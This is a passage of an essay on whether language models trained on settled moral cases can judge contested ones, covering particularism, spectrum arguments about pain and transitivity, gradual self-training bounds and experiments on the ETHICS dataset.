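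These results are now mainly of historical interest, because current frontier models can multiply much larger numbers by reasoning at length or running code. But studies of how training produces such abilities still give mixed results. *OMEGA* (2025), which Dziri co-wrote, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen models on mathematics problems. The models improved markedly on more complex problems of the same type, but much less on problems that required them to combine skills they had practiced separately. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is more encouraging. After reinforcement learning on problems that combined two known functions, a model could also solve problems that combined more of them, but ordinary training on the same data did not produce this ability. Lin and colleagues reported in 2026 that planning procedures failed to transfer between graphs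 and ordinary language, which shows that some of the difficulty remains, at least in small models.

If the more encouraging result carried over to ethics, developers would have a good reason to train on settled cases that combine several features. But all these experiments used parts that work the same way in every combination. "Twice" has the same effect on "jump" as on "walk," and f is the same function inside g as on its own. A model could do very well on such problems by learning that parts never change, the assumption that holists reject.

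Language models, however, handle interactions all the time. "Fake" changes what "gun" contributes to a sentence, and "hardly" makes "a masterpiece" an insult. A large network can also represent the fact that duress cancels a promise. It could represent any of the 1,013 interactions, but the settled cases may not provide enough evidence for it to learn which ones are real.

### Finite rules for variable reasons

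Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that holism does not support particularism, because a feature's moral weight can change with context and still follow a short rule. On their reading of Kant, for example, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favor if the happiness and the means to it are consistent with the moral law, and otherwise counts for nothing.

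Dancy replies that if holism is true, any such principle would be a "cosmic accident," a pattern that holds for no underlying reason. An accidental pattern in the settled cases used for training would give us no reason to expect the same pattern in contested ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, generalists answer that whether the pattern is accidental depends on the underlying nature of morality. For example, if being good simply is being non-malicious pleasure, it is no accident that malicious pleasure is never good.

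McKeever and Ridge also make the positive argument that wise people could hardly judge many new situations reliably, as they do, unless a finite number of features served as reasons and a finite number of enablers and defeaters affected them in regular ways. If so, there is a pattern for a model to learn. Critics respond that the argument exaggerates how far practical wisdom extends, and that a real skill can fail in completely new circumstances. This objection is serious for contested ethics, because someone could be wise about promises between friends and still judge some contested cases poorly.

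Berker argues that the most extreme form of particularism defeats itself. Particularists say that no finite formula determines which features are reasons or how reasons combine into a verdict. Berker compares this to a physics in which the force between two particles depends irregularly on every other particle, and no rule combines the individual forces into a total. We would no longer know what it meant to say that one particle exerts a force on another. Likewise, if a reason for an act has no stable relation to either the facts or the final verdict, it is unclear what it means for that reason to "count in favor" of the act.

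Even if Berker is wrong, extreme particularism is no more of a problem for training on settled cases than for training on contested ones. A neural network with fixed weights is a finite formula, so under extreme particularism it could not capture every moral truth, however many contested cases its training included. It could still be right about the cases people actually bring to it.

John Horty shows in detail how a few rules can produce reasons that vary. In *Reasons as Defaults* (2007), he uses default rules, which support a conclusion unless something blocks them. A simple set for promises might be:

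1. If you promised to do something, do it.
2. If you made the promise because of a threat, disregard rule 1.
3. If you freely confirmed the promise after the threat was over, disregard rule 2.

The woman's promise is a reason if nobody threatened her. If her friend threatened her, rule 2 removes the reason, and rule 3 can restore it. The reasoning is nonmonotonic because adding facts can overturn earlier conclusions, but the rules never change. Horty takes this as evidence that holism is compatible with principles. His logic can be used to work out what follows from a set of rules and their priorities, but someone still has to find the right rules and priorities.

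Another reply is that most of the 1,013 interactions are probably negligible. People who design experiments often make a similar assumption, because interactions among many factors at once tend to be small. Suppose only five matter. There are about 8.8 trillion ways to choose five interactions out of 1,013, or about 2⁴³, so roughly 43 yes-or-no answers would identify the right five if each answer eliminated half of the remaining possibilities. Real labels are much less informative than that, and we would still need to learn how strong the five interactions are. But the number of possible interactions doesn't prove that the problem is hopeless.

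People also agree about many important interactions between moral reasons. Dancy's examples are persuasive because nearly everyone agrees that duress cancels a promise and that a torturer's pleasure does not excuse him. A training set could include these agreed exceptions as well as the rules, and pretraining text already contains many of them, from contract law to novels about blackmail. If training on settled cases mainly elicits what a model already represents, the presence of these exceptions in pretraining text is a better reason for optimism than any argument about the number of terms.

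The same problem arises when people disagree about an interaction itself. Almost everyone thinks that a promise made at gunpoint is not binding. But suppose a man agrees to sell a kidney because he cannot otherwise pay his rent. Some people think that poverty undermines his consent much as a threat would. Others think that he has made a hard choice among bad options and that ignoring his consent would wrong him further. We can learn from the agreed cases that some kinds of pressure cancel consent, but not whether poverty is one of them. Learning a fixed trade-off between welfare and autonomy would not help, because people disagree about whether his consent has any weight at all.

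### Guarini's small networks

Dancy suggested that neural networks might show how someone could learn to make moral judgments without principles. Marcello Guarini tested the idea in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* (2006). He trained small networks on short descriptions of one person killing another or allowing another to die, with details such as the motive or the consequences. Each case had a label for whether the act was acceptable. The networks received no moral principles but could still classify some new cases of the same kind correctly.

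Guarini concluded that some moral classification is possible without consulting explicit principles. This supports particularism only weakly, since a network's weights may encode a regular pattern that nobody has written down. The cases were also few and simple, and Guarini had already chosen which features to describe.

Guarini's other conclusion matters more for contested ethics. When people notice that two of their verdicts conflict, they change one of them, and he argued that principles best explain this reclassification. Someone who approves of letting one patient die but condemns letting a similar one die needs some idea of which difference matters before she can decide which verdict to revise. A developer can change a network's answer by changing a label, but has to know which label is mistaken.

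### Finding the features that matter

A model cannot correctly weigh a feature it has not detected. Moral vignettes usually make the relevant features easy to detect, because they leave out most irrelevant details and use words such as "steal" and "lie" that make the stakes clear. In real situations, the relevant features are mixed in with details such as the weather, the furniture and people's unrelated complaints.

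The same moral concern can also look completely different from one case to the next. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) cites a dataset that puts kicking a child out of his own birthday party in the same category of moral concern as not telling one's mother about smoking weed. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to assign such categories. It learned the training examples almost perfectly but did much worse on new ones. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 210,000 examples made no difference on one dataset and very little on another, while accuracy kept rising on a comparison task of judging whether film reviews were positive. The researchers attribute this to models relying on similar wording. Disagreement among the people who labeled the moral cases could also have limited accuracy, and BERT is a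 poor guide to what current models can do.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Discerning What Matters*. They asked six models and a group of lay people to identify the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. Several hundred other people, also non-experts, then compared pairs of answers. In the first experiment, which used 12 vignettes from published research, four of the six models were significantly better than the lay people at identifying relevant features. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that the best of them, GPT-4o, would win about 58% of such comparisons.

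For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote 12 new vignettes based on unpublished everyday stories. They removed morally loaded language and surrounded the relevant features with irrelevant details. This time, no model was significantly better than the lay people at finding those features, and three were significantly worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would win only about 41% of comparisons with the lay people on this measure. But no model was significantly worse at explaining why features mattered or at reaching a clear conclusion. Professional philosophers did no better than the lay people on any measure.

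The reversal suggests that the models had a weakness that the tidy vignettes did not reveal, though the models may also have done better in the first experiment because they had seen those vignettes in training. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the models, since the researchers chose the best of several human answers to each vignette but used each model's first answer. They did this in both experiments, so it does not explain why the results changed.

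A July 2026 study by an overlapping team, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026), reached a more optimistic conclusion. The team generated 1,000 moral vignettes and asked eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list the morally relevant features. They then repeated the question after adding distractions, such as an emotional but unrelated story, irrelevant details or an old chat about something else. Some of the added details would matter morally in other circumstances but did not matter in the case at hand. This comes close to testing one half of holism, the idea that a feature which is usually a reason may sometimes count for nothing.

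The researchers measured how similar in meaning each model's two lists were, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Average scores were between 0.80 and 0.86, while lists for unrelated vignettes scored between 0.57 and 0.69. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what the list was about. A much smaller and older model scored close to the unrelated-vignette range in several conditions, so the measure can detect at least large failures.

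The measure may miss small but important changes. Suppose a model lists ten features of the original case and leaves one out when distractions are added. If the other nine have close matches that score 0.87 and the missing one's best match scores 0.60, the average is still 0.84, even if the missing feature was that someone had been threatened. The researchers acknowledge that the measure may be too coarse. They also point out that stability is necessary for moral sensitivity but not sufficient, because a model that gave the same generic list every time would score perfectly.

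The two studies do not directly contradict each other. In the earlier one, people judged whose answer was better, while in the later one, researchers compared each model only with itself. The later models may well be better at ignoring noise, but the studies used different methods, so their results can't show by how much.

Neither study tested whether models recognize when one detail changes the moral significance of another. A model could list "she made a promise" as a reason to go both when the woman promised freely and when her friend threatened her. Researchers could test for this by adding a detail like the threat, then asking the model whether the promise is now a reason for the act, a reason against it or no reason at all. They could score the answers for threats and sadistic pleasure, where people agree. People disagree about the man selling his kidney, so in that case researchers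 could learn only which view the model had adopted.

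## Reasoning step by step from clear cases to contested ones

If moral reasons can change with context, carrying a verdict from one case to a very different one is risky. Small steps seem safer, because any new consideration should be easy to notice when each case differs only slightly from the last. A judge could start with the promise broken to see a film, replace the film with a concert, then a family party, then a dinner with an employer, and eventually reach the stranger's job interview. The experiments on verifiable tasks give this idea some support, since training on questions of one difficulty helped most with questions of nearly the same difficulty.

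But a series of small steps can lead to a conclusion that hardly anyone accepts. Philosophers have studied this problem mostly with examples about pain.

### From torture to a hangnail

Suppose you must endure either two years of torture or four years of pain that is just noticeably milder. Most people would choose the two years. They would also choose the four years over eight years of slightly milder pain. If we keep doubling the time and slightly reducing the pain, we eventually reach the discomfort of a hangnail. If that takes 40 steps, the hangnail lasts about 2.2 trillion years, roughly 160 times the age of the universe. Each option seemed worse than the one before, so the hangnail should be worse than the torture, yet most people would choose the hangnail.

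This is a spectrum argument, which links two distant cases by many small steps that each look acceptable. Larry Temkin made this one famous, developing an idea of Stuart Rachels. Pummer (2017), in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*, states it more carefully:

1. A finite series of pains leads from torture to a hangnail, with only a slight difference in intensity between neighbors.
2. However long a pain lasts, a slightly milder pain would be worse if it lasted long enough.
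3. If A is worse than B, and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C.
4. Therefore, some number of years with a hangnail is worse than two years of torture.

The third premise is that "worse than" is transitive. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Pummer mentions similar arguments about trade-offs between the severity of illnesses and the number of people who have them.

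### The self-torturer

Warren Quinn's example of the self-torturer presents the same difficulty as a series of choices. *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, by Voorhoeve and Binmore, calls the self-torturer Alice. She wears a device that gives her a constant electric current, with a dial that has 1,001 settings, from 0 to 1,000. Once a week she may turn it up by one setting and receive $10,000, but she can never turn it down. She cannot feel any difference between neighboring settings, so taking the money always seems sensible. After 1,000 weeks she has $10 million and is in so much pain that she would give it all back to return to 0.

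Quinn concluded that Alice should choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it, even if one more turn looks better when she gets there. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman think she need not choose an exact point. Asgeirsson explains in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy* that they think Alice wants a relatively pain-free life. This is a vague project that no single turn ruins, and it permits her to stop anywhere within a rough range.

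Voorhoeve and Binmore object that Quinn's description contradicts itself. If every setting on Alice's dial felt exactly like the next, setting 1,000 would feel like setting 0. Although she might be unable to tell two neighboring settings apart by comparing only those two, the chance that she feels a given level of pain must change somewhere on the way up. But the puzzle returns if we suppose that each turn hurts very slightly more and that $10,000 always seems worth the extra pain.

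Both examples resemble the sorites paradox, in which repeating a small, seemingly harmless step many times leads to an absurd conclusion. If the woman must pay $5 for the taxi, and one more cent never affects whether she must pay, then after 499,500 steps she must pay $5,000. Most philosophers reject the premise that one more cent never makes a difference.

Temkin denies that his argument is a sorites, because a sorites treats an insignificant difference as no difference at all, whereas each step in the pain spectrum is supposed to make things significantly worse. Pummer is inclined to agree, but thinks that anyone who accepts the second premise should also accept a closely related one. If some pain is worse than two years of torture, then so is a slightly milder pain that lasts much longer. Applying this premise repeatedly leads to the hangnail conclusion without assuming transitivity, and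 this version of the argument does have the form of a sorites.

The two puzzles may still have different solutions. Nobody who understands the word "bald" thinks that a man with one dense ponytail and no other hair isn't bald, but some philosophers do accept the hangnail conclusion. Pummer (2020), in *Sorites On What Matters*, argues that spectrum arguments differ from sorites arguments in content, so we should not assume that the correct response to one is also correct for the other.

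### What each response costs

Some philosophers accept the conclusion because they distrust our intuitions about very large numbers. Nobody can imagine 2.2 trillion years, so we may treat it as merely a very long time. Accepting the conclusion lets them keep every premise, but a similar argument about numbers of people would imply that we should let one person be tortured to spare enough others a hangnail. A model that gave this advice would lose most users' trust, even if the advice were correct.

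Temkin and Rachels have challenged transitivity instead. On one defense of their view, an outcome's value depends partly on what we compare it with. For example, duration might matter most when two pains are nearly equal in intensity, and intensity might matter most when they differ greatly in it. Handfield replies in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity* that this view of value at most makes failures of transitivity possible, and does not show that any occur.

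Giving up transitivity would also cause serious problems. We often choose among several options by comparing two at a time and dropping the worse one until one is left. If "better than" can go in a circle, the winner may depend on which pair we compare first. Asgeirsson adds that the change would affect many of the best models in economics and decision theory. Nebel (2018) argues that the same reasoning, applied to series that mix good and bad experiences, implies that a good outcome can be worse than one that is not good. Temkin himself now presents the argument as a dilemma and does not firmly reject transitivity.

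If we reject the second premise, at least one step in the series fails. One way to do this is to put a limit on how much duration can matter. Suppose torture has an intensity of 41, a hangnail has an intensity of 1, and the badness of t years of pain is

badness = intensity × t / (t + 10)

Two years of torture then has a badness of about 6.8. If each pain is one unit milder than the one before and lasts twice as long, badness rises at each of the first seven steps. The eighth step, from 256 years at intensity 34 to 512 years at intensity 33, lowers it from 32.7 to 32.4. Longer durations could only postpone such a drop, because the badness of a hangnail stays below 1 however long it lasts.

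Formulas like this are consistent and avoid the conclusion, but they imply that 512 years of near-torture is only about 2% worse than 256 years. Pummer finds such a limit very implausible. The alternative is that, somewhere in the series, a barely noticeable reduction in intensity outweighs any increase in duration, and he compares this to fanaticism. He calls both options hypersensitivity to intensity. He says the argument provides at most weak reason to reject transitivity, but does not say which premise we should give up.

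A less drastic response is that in some steps, the longer pain is neither better nor worse than its neighbor, or that it is indeterminate which is worse. Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018), in *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*, find that these replies succeed formally but have problems of their own. One is that the incommensurability has to be extreme. To block the argument, even a trillion years of slightly milder pain must be neither better nor worse than two years of the original pain. It is easy to believe that this might be true of four years, but Pummer considers the trillion-year claim only slightly more plausible than saying that the trillion years would be better.

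Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) discuss a similar series of populations, ending with a very large one. They argue that some populations in the series are only "almost better" than the ones before them, and that this relation is not transitive. Roughly, one option is almost better than another if nearly every reasonable way of weighing them ranks the first higher.

Suppose there are 40 reasonable ways of weighing intensity against duration, and a different one of the 40 steps in the pain spectrum fails under each. Then any given step holds under 39 of the 40, but no way of weighing supports every step, and each can still rank torture as worse than the hangnail. Forty people labeling data could disagree in the same way. A developer who kept the majority label would record every step as making things worse, by 39 votes to 1. A model that learned these labels and applied transitivity would conclude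 that the hangnail is worse than torture, which none of the 40 people accepts.

Voorhoeve and Binmore think such intuitions come from a shortcut. When two options are similar in one respect and clearly different in another, people often ignore the small difference. Suppose three job applicants score 2, 3 and 4 for intelligence and 6, 4 and 2 for experience. An employer who ignores one-point differences will prefer the first applicant to the second, and the second to the third, because each has more experience. But the first and third differ by two points in intelligence, so if she cares most about intelligence, she will prefer the third to the first, which makes her preferences circular.

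In experiments, Amos Tversky led people into circular preferences like these, and when he pointed this out, they typically thought they must have made a mistake. The pain spectrum fits the pattern well. Neighboring pains have similar intensities, so people compare only the durations, but nobody can ignore the difference between torture and a hangnail. This explanation seems to me the most useful for a developer because it predicts when step-by-step judgments will mislead. A model trained on people's comparisons of similar cases could easily learn the same shortcut. But we can't tell from the explanation which step is wrong, and Voorhoeve and Binmore admit that people may still feel drawn to the same choices after seeing the problem.

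### Training a model in small steps

Machine-learning researchers use a similar procedure, called gradual self-training. A developer trains a model on labeled data and then gives it a batch of slightly different, unlabeled data. The model labels the batch, trains on its own labels, and repeats the process on a batch that differs a little more.

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, trained a model to classify the gender of American high school seniors in portraits from 1905 to 1935 and tested it on portraits from 1969 to 1973. Accuracy was 98% on new photos from the early period but only 75% on the later ones. When the model labeled the later photos directly and trained on those labels (direct self-training), accuracy rose to 77%. When it repeated this process through the intervening years in order (gradual self-training), accuracy reached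 84%. The benefit was much larger for handwritten digits rotated by up to 60 degrees, where direct self-training gave 33% and gradual self-training gave 88%.

Kumar and colleagues also proved a limit on how bad the result can be. In simplified form,

loss after T steps ≤ β^(T+1) × (starting loss + sampling error), where β = 2 / (1 − ρR)

Here ρ is the largest shift between neighboring batches, and 1/R is the margin, the distance that training is meant to keep between the examples and the model's boundary between the two labels. The loss is always at least the share of wrong answers, and the sampling error shrinks as batches grow. The proof also assumes that some classifier the model could learn does well on each batch, that every shift is smaller than the margin, and that the proportion of each label stays the same.

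Because β is at least 2, the guarantee weakens quickly. With a starting loss of 1% and unlimited data, the bound on the loss is at least 64% after five steps, and after six steps it guarantees nothing. Kumar and colleagues constructed examples in which the loss does grow exponentially until it reaches 50%, so the problem is not just a weakness of the proof.

Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved a much better bound under broader assumptions:

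final error ≤ starting error + O(TΔ + T/√n) + Õ(1/√(nT))

O and Õ leave out constants, and Õ also leaves out slowly growing factors. Δ is the average distance between neighboring batches and n is the number of examples in each, so TΔ is the length of the whole path. Errors now add up instead of multiplying. If we take twice as many steps, each half as long, TΔ stays the same, T/√n doubles, and the last term shrinks. So there is a best number of steps, and taking more can make the result worse. A direct path also gives a smaller bound, because any detour increases TΔ.

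These conditions are hard to meet in ethics. The distance that Wang and colleagues use covers labels as well as inputs, so two batches of similar stories are far apart if their correct verdicts differ. Nobody can measure that distance without knowing the correct verdicts. The margin is also a problem, because when a fare or a pain changes gradually from case to case, some cases fall right next to the boundary.

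Kumar and colleagues found that the kind of small step matters too. In one experiment, they gradually replaced some digits at their original angles with fully rotated ones. Each batch was almost the same mix as the one before, but every replacement was a large jump. Gradual self-training gave 33.5% accuracy, no better than working on the rotated digits directly. For the same reason, a developer who added a few more contested cases to each batch of settled ones would not be moving gradually, and would need cases that are themselves intermediate.

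Their method also requires the model to turn each leaning into a definite answer before training on it. When the model trained on probabilities instead, accuracy on the rotated digits fell from 84% to 44%, because training a model on its own probabilities changes it little. In borderline moral cases, forcing a definite answer carries the same risk as the confidence loss, and the model would also rely on each forced answer when it judged the next case.

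In chess, Burns and colleagues took small steps between models instead of between cases. A weak model labeled puzzles to train a somewhat stronger one, which labeled puzzles for the next, and so on through two intermediate models to the final one. This bootstrapping recovered more of the performance gap than training the final model directly on the weakest model's labels, especially when the final model was largest. Accuracy kept rising with the final model's size, whereas it leveled off under direct training.

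Bootstrapping makes sense for chess because direct training worked well across small gaps between models and badly across large ones. Large gaps had not been a particular problem on the language tasks, and preliminary experiments showed only small gains from bootstrapping there. They showed no gains in predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, a task that resembles moral judgment more than chess does because its labels record people's preferences.

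### Mistakes that add up and steps that all look right

A long chain can fail because the judge makes a mistake along the way. If it gets each of 40 steps right with a probability of 99%, and mistakes are independent, the chance that it gets them all right is

0.99^40 ≈ 0.67

A model would need to be about 99.87% reliable at each step to be 95% reliable over the whole chain. The problem can be worse in gradual self-training, because the model trains on its earlier mistakes.

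An answer key keeps errors from building up over a long chain of reasoning. In mathematics, a developer can check the model's work every ten steps, when the chance of a mistake so far is about 10%, and return to the last correct result if there is one. In ethics, a developer can do this only while the chain passes through settled cases, because contested cases have no answer key.

The pain spectrum is a different hazard, because a model could match most people's verdict on all 40 steps and still arrive at the hangnail conclusion. Making the model more reliable at each step would not help, and neither would checking each step separately, since the checker would presumably approve them all. We have to accept the conclusion of a valid mathematical proof with true premises, however surprising it is, but many people are more confident that the pain spectrum's conclusion is false than that any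 single premise is true.

That is a consistent position. Suppose a judge accepts transitivity and is 95% sure that no hangnail is worse than two years of torture. It must then be at least 95% sure that one of the 40 steps is wrong. But if it has no idea which one, it can still give each step a nearly 98% chance of being right. Multiplying those probabilities as if the steps were independent would give a 38% chance that all the steps are right, but the judge should put that chance at no more than 5%.

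### What a judge could do

A judge that reasons in small steps should regularly compare its latest case directly with the first one. If that comparison contradicts the chain's conclusion, the judge should report the conclusion with less confidence than it had in the individual steps.

The judge could also reason from clear cases on both sides. The series from the film to the interview may suggest that the woman should keep her promise, because each new reason for breaking it is only slightly better than the last. Another series could start with the drowning child and continue with a child with a broken arm, a stranger with a broken arm, and a stranger who will lose his home unless she helps. If this series leads to the opposite verdict on the interview, small steps alone cannot settle the case. The judge could then report how far each series went before its verdicts became doubtful.

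Voorhoeve and Binmore suggest a way for Alice to revise her preferences, which a judge could adapt. She compares each setting with setting 0 by asking how much money would make her indifferent between the two. She orders the settings so that successive ones are far apart and she cannot rely on their similarity. If she would need $60,000 to stay at 0 instead of moving to setting 11, but would pay up to $50,000 to avoid setting 749, then 11 is better than 749. She can check this by comparing 11 and 749 directly, and by repeating the exercise with setting 1,000 as the baseline. If the answers conflict, she has to decide which method she trusts more.

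A judge could compare many cases about promises with one settled case, in a scrambled order, and then repeat this with another settled case. If both rounds produced the same ranking, it would be less likely to result from how the cases were arranged. The ranking could still be wrong, because any ranking based on a numerical score is transitive, even if the score gives loyalty too much or too little weight.

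If the conflict remains, the judge could list the claims that cannot all be true and explain what would be lost by giving up each one. That would be more honest than quietly rejecting whichever claim is easiest to drop, especially since Temkin expects people to disagree about this for years.

People may still need to act before anyone solves the puzzle. *Betterness, Spectrum Cases and the Challenge to Transitivity in Axiology* argues that there are several ways to choose the best option from a whole spectrum, whether or not "better than" is transitive. Alice could consider all 1,001 combinations of pain and money together and choose one she finds acceptable. *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness* (2013) considers a more cautious policy of keeping what one has when the alternatives are incommensurable with it. This can prevent a series of trades that each look reasonable but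 leave someone worse off than at the start. A judge could treat its own verdicts similarly, keeping those it can defend directly and leaving a case open when only a long chain of steps supports a verdict.

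## Experiments with moral data

Most experiments on moral data use questions that people agree on, so at best they show that a model generalizes from some settled cases to others. A few use dilemmas that divide people, but they don't measure whether the model's verdicts are correct. None of the experiments trains a model on settled cases and then tests it on contested ones.

### How researchers built ETHICS

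The most common moral dataset in this research is ETHICS, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021. It contains more than 130,000 scenarios about justice, deontology, virtue ethics, utilitarianism and commonsense morality. In one commonsense item, someone has fed expired meat to a neighbor's dog. In a deontology item, the model has to judge whether "But I'm not in the mood for a meeting" is a reasonable excuse from someone who should be preparing for one.

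Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, describe how the dataset was built. Its creators paid online workers in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom to write short scenarios, then had several people label each one. They discarded a scenario as ambiguous unless enough raters agreed, for example four out of five. They took longer stories from the Reddit forum AITA, where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and again kept only those on which the votes strongly agreed.

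This process selects for settled cases, though not perfectly. If 95% of people would call an act wrong, at least four of five raters will agree about 98% of the time. But if people are evenly divided, at least four of five will still agree about 38% of the time by chance. A few contested cases may therefore remain in the data with effectively random labels.

ETHICS also has a "Hard Test" set, which its creators produced by adversarial filtering. This typically means training a model on the data and looking for examples it still gets wrong. The filtered set has fewer items that a model can answer from superficial cues, such as a violent word. The item about the dog could fool a model that notices only that someone fed an animal.

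The consensus filter applied to the whole dataset, so people agreed about the hard items too. "Hard" means hard for a particular model, much as it did when Kordi and colleagues ranked exam questions. A model that learned from the easier items and did well on the Hard Test would show easy-to-hard generalization, but only among settled cases. We could learn nothing from its score about whether the woman may break her promise to drive a stranger to a job interview.

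In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024) question whether knowledge of moral theory leads to good behavior, citing psychologists' distinction between how people think about morality and how they behave. This question matters a great deal for an AI system that acts on its own, but less for a moral judge, whose job is to give verdicts.

### Weak supervisors and moral labels

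Burns and colleagues used four of the five parts of ETHICS among their 22 language datasets, leaving out commonsense morality. For confidentiality, they numbered the datasets in their graphs instead of naming them, so readers can't tell whether the strong models outperformed their weak supervisors on the moral ones. The median across all 22 datasets can't show this either, because it could be high even if the strong models had failed on all four.

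Their weakest results came from reward modeling, the task of predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the performance gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when they were not much larger than their supervisors. Contested moral verdicts might resemble these preferences more than answers to science questions, since verdicts and preferences can both depend on how someone weighs several considerations. If so, we should expect weak labels to recover less of the performance gap in ethics than the results on other language tasks suggest.

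The comparison is loose, however, because people choose between chatbot replies for many reasons, including accuracy, length and tone, and most of these choices have little to do with ethics. Burns and colleagues list the contrast between reward modeling and the other language tasks as an open question. One possible explanation is that the preferences were not salient to the models. When the researchers first finetuned the models on the text of the replies, without preference labels, students recovered roughly 10 to 20 percentage points more of the gap. Finetuning a model on many moral discussions before training it on verdicts might help in a similar way. But even complete success in reward modeling would only show that a model predicts people's preferences well.

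EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with a supervisor of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 8 billion, and identified some of the results on moral data. On three ETHICS datasets, the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model all scored above 0.999 on ROC AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive example than to a randomly chosen negative one. This left almost no gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model for the student to recover, and EleutherAI excluded these datasets from its other results. At least one other ETHICS dataset left a gap, and the student outperformed its supervisor on it.

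A nearly perfect score from such a small model is suspicious. It may mean that these questions become very easy after some training, or that their wording or format reveals the labels. In either case, the questions can't show whether a stronger model has better moral judgment than a weaker one.

*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) used the commonsense part of ETHICS. Some of its prompts ask whether "a normal (American) person" would find the behavior in a story acceptable. This wording follows *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset* (2023), in which Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel found that GPT-4 did much better than earlier models. They took this to suggest that learning common human values is not the hard problem in AI ethics.

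These prompts are explicitly worded to elicit the raters' rule, which can't be told apart from the correct moral rule on settled cases. The difference matters on a contested case, where it could be a fact that 60% of Americans would tell the woman to keep her promise even if there were no fact about whether she should.

*A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* reports that strong students also outperform weak supervisors in those three areas. These areas are closer to what developers need in practice, but success in them would not show that a model can resolve moral disagreements.

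### A test in which models score no better than chance

Scores on ETHICS vary so much between studies that they are hard to interpret. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, turned items from four parts of the dataset into A-or-B questions. Nine models, including GPT-4o, averaged 50.3%, about what guessing would give.

Kim and Flanigan then told the models that experts or most people favored a particular answer. On factual questions, helpful hints led the models to change a wrong answer to the right one 40% of the time, and misleading hints led them to change a right answer to the wrong one 32% of the time. On moral questions, both rates were about 37%. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models give in to pressure on moral questions regardless of whether it improves their answers.

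That may be true, but the chance-level scores make the evidence weak. In both conditions, the hint contradicts the model's first answer. If the labels have no relation to the model's answers, "right" and "wrong" divide those answers at random, so the model should change both kinds equally often. The weakest of the nine models showed this pattern on factual questions, where it got 53% right at first and followed helpful and misleading hints at nearly the same rate.

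GPT-4o can surely recognize that expired meat is bad for a dog, so its score probably reflects a problem with the questions or labels more than an inability to judge the cases. Before comparing settled and contested cases, researchers would need to confirm that models do well on the settled ones.

### Moral labels without human raters

Alizadeh and colleagues tested whether pretrained models can label moral cases without human labels. They used Internal Coherence Maximization, the algorithm Wen and colleagues used to search for a set of mutually predictable labels.

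Trying every possible set would take far too long. With only 100 yes-or-no questions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ sets of labels. The algorithm therefore searches step by step:

1. It gives a few examples random labels.
2. It picks an example, which may be new or already labeled, and proposes a label for it.
3. It fixes any contradictions, such as labels that make A better than B and B better than A.
4. It keeps the change if the overall score improves, and sometimes even if the score gets worse.
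5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 with other examples.

Accepting some changes for the worse stops the search from getting stuck with a mediocre set of labels. In simulated annealing, the standard method of this kind, the probability of accepting a change that lowers the score by d is

P(accept) = e^(−d/T)

where T is a "temperature" that falls as the search goes on. If d is 2, the probability is about 61% when T is 4, but only 2% when T is 0.5. The search therefore explores widely at first and becomes more selective later. Once it ends, developers can finetune the model on the labels it has found.

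The researchers applied this method to four open models and about 1,000 questions from each of four parts of ETHICS, leaving out virtue ethics. On commonsense morality, the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B was 65% accurate when it simply answered the questions and 86% accurate with the method. Its accuracy rose from about 58% to 80% on deontology and justice, but only from 52% to 60% on the utilitarian questions. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B reached 94% on deontology and justice but 82% on the utilitarian questions, up from 76%. Finetuning on the method's labels usually worked about as well as finetuning on human labels.

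This is some of the most direct evidence that elicitation can work in ethics. Pretrained models evidently represent ordinary moral judgments saliently enough for a search without human labels to find them. The models may also have seen some of the ETHICS questions in pretraining, since the dataset had been public for years.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the weak utilitarian results to the difficulty of weighing trade-offs and adding up consequences for different people. But their example of a utilitarian question involves little of that. The model must judge which of two afternoons of hide-and-seek was more pleasant, one when a little brother giggled a lot or one when he got tired enough to nap without whining. I suspect the difficulty comes more from comparing two fairly similar things. Burns and colleagues got their weakest results on reward modeling, which also requires comparisons.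 Two results from such different experiments are little evidence of a pattern, but they fit the worry that models handle clear verdicts better than matters of degree.

The researchers also had models judge 8,094 statements that people of various identities have, or should have, certain human rights. The method's error rate was 4.1%, compared with about 12% for the pretrained models and 10% for the chat models. However, the expected answer to every statement is "true", which favors an algorithm that scores labels by how well they predict each other.

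On contested cases, coherence would be a poor guide to correctness. Across 100 cases like the job interview, labels that always favor loyalty could be highly predictable, and so could labels that always favor the stranger's welfare. The algorithm would pick whichever set the model predicted better, perhaps because that view is more common in its training text.

### Dilemmas that divide people

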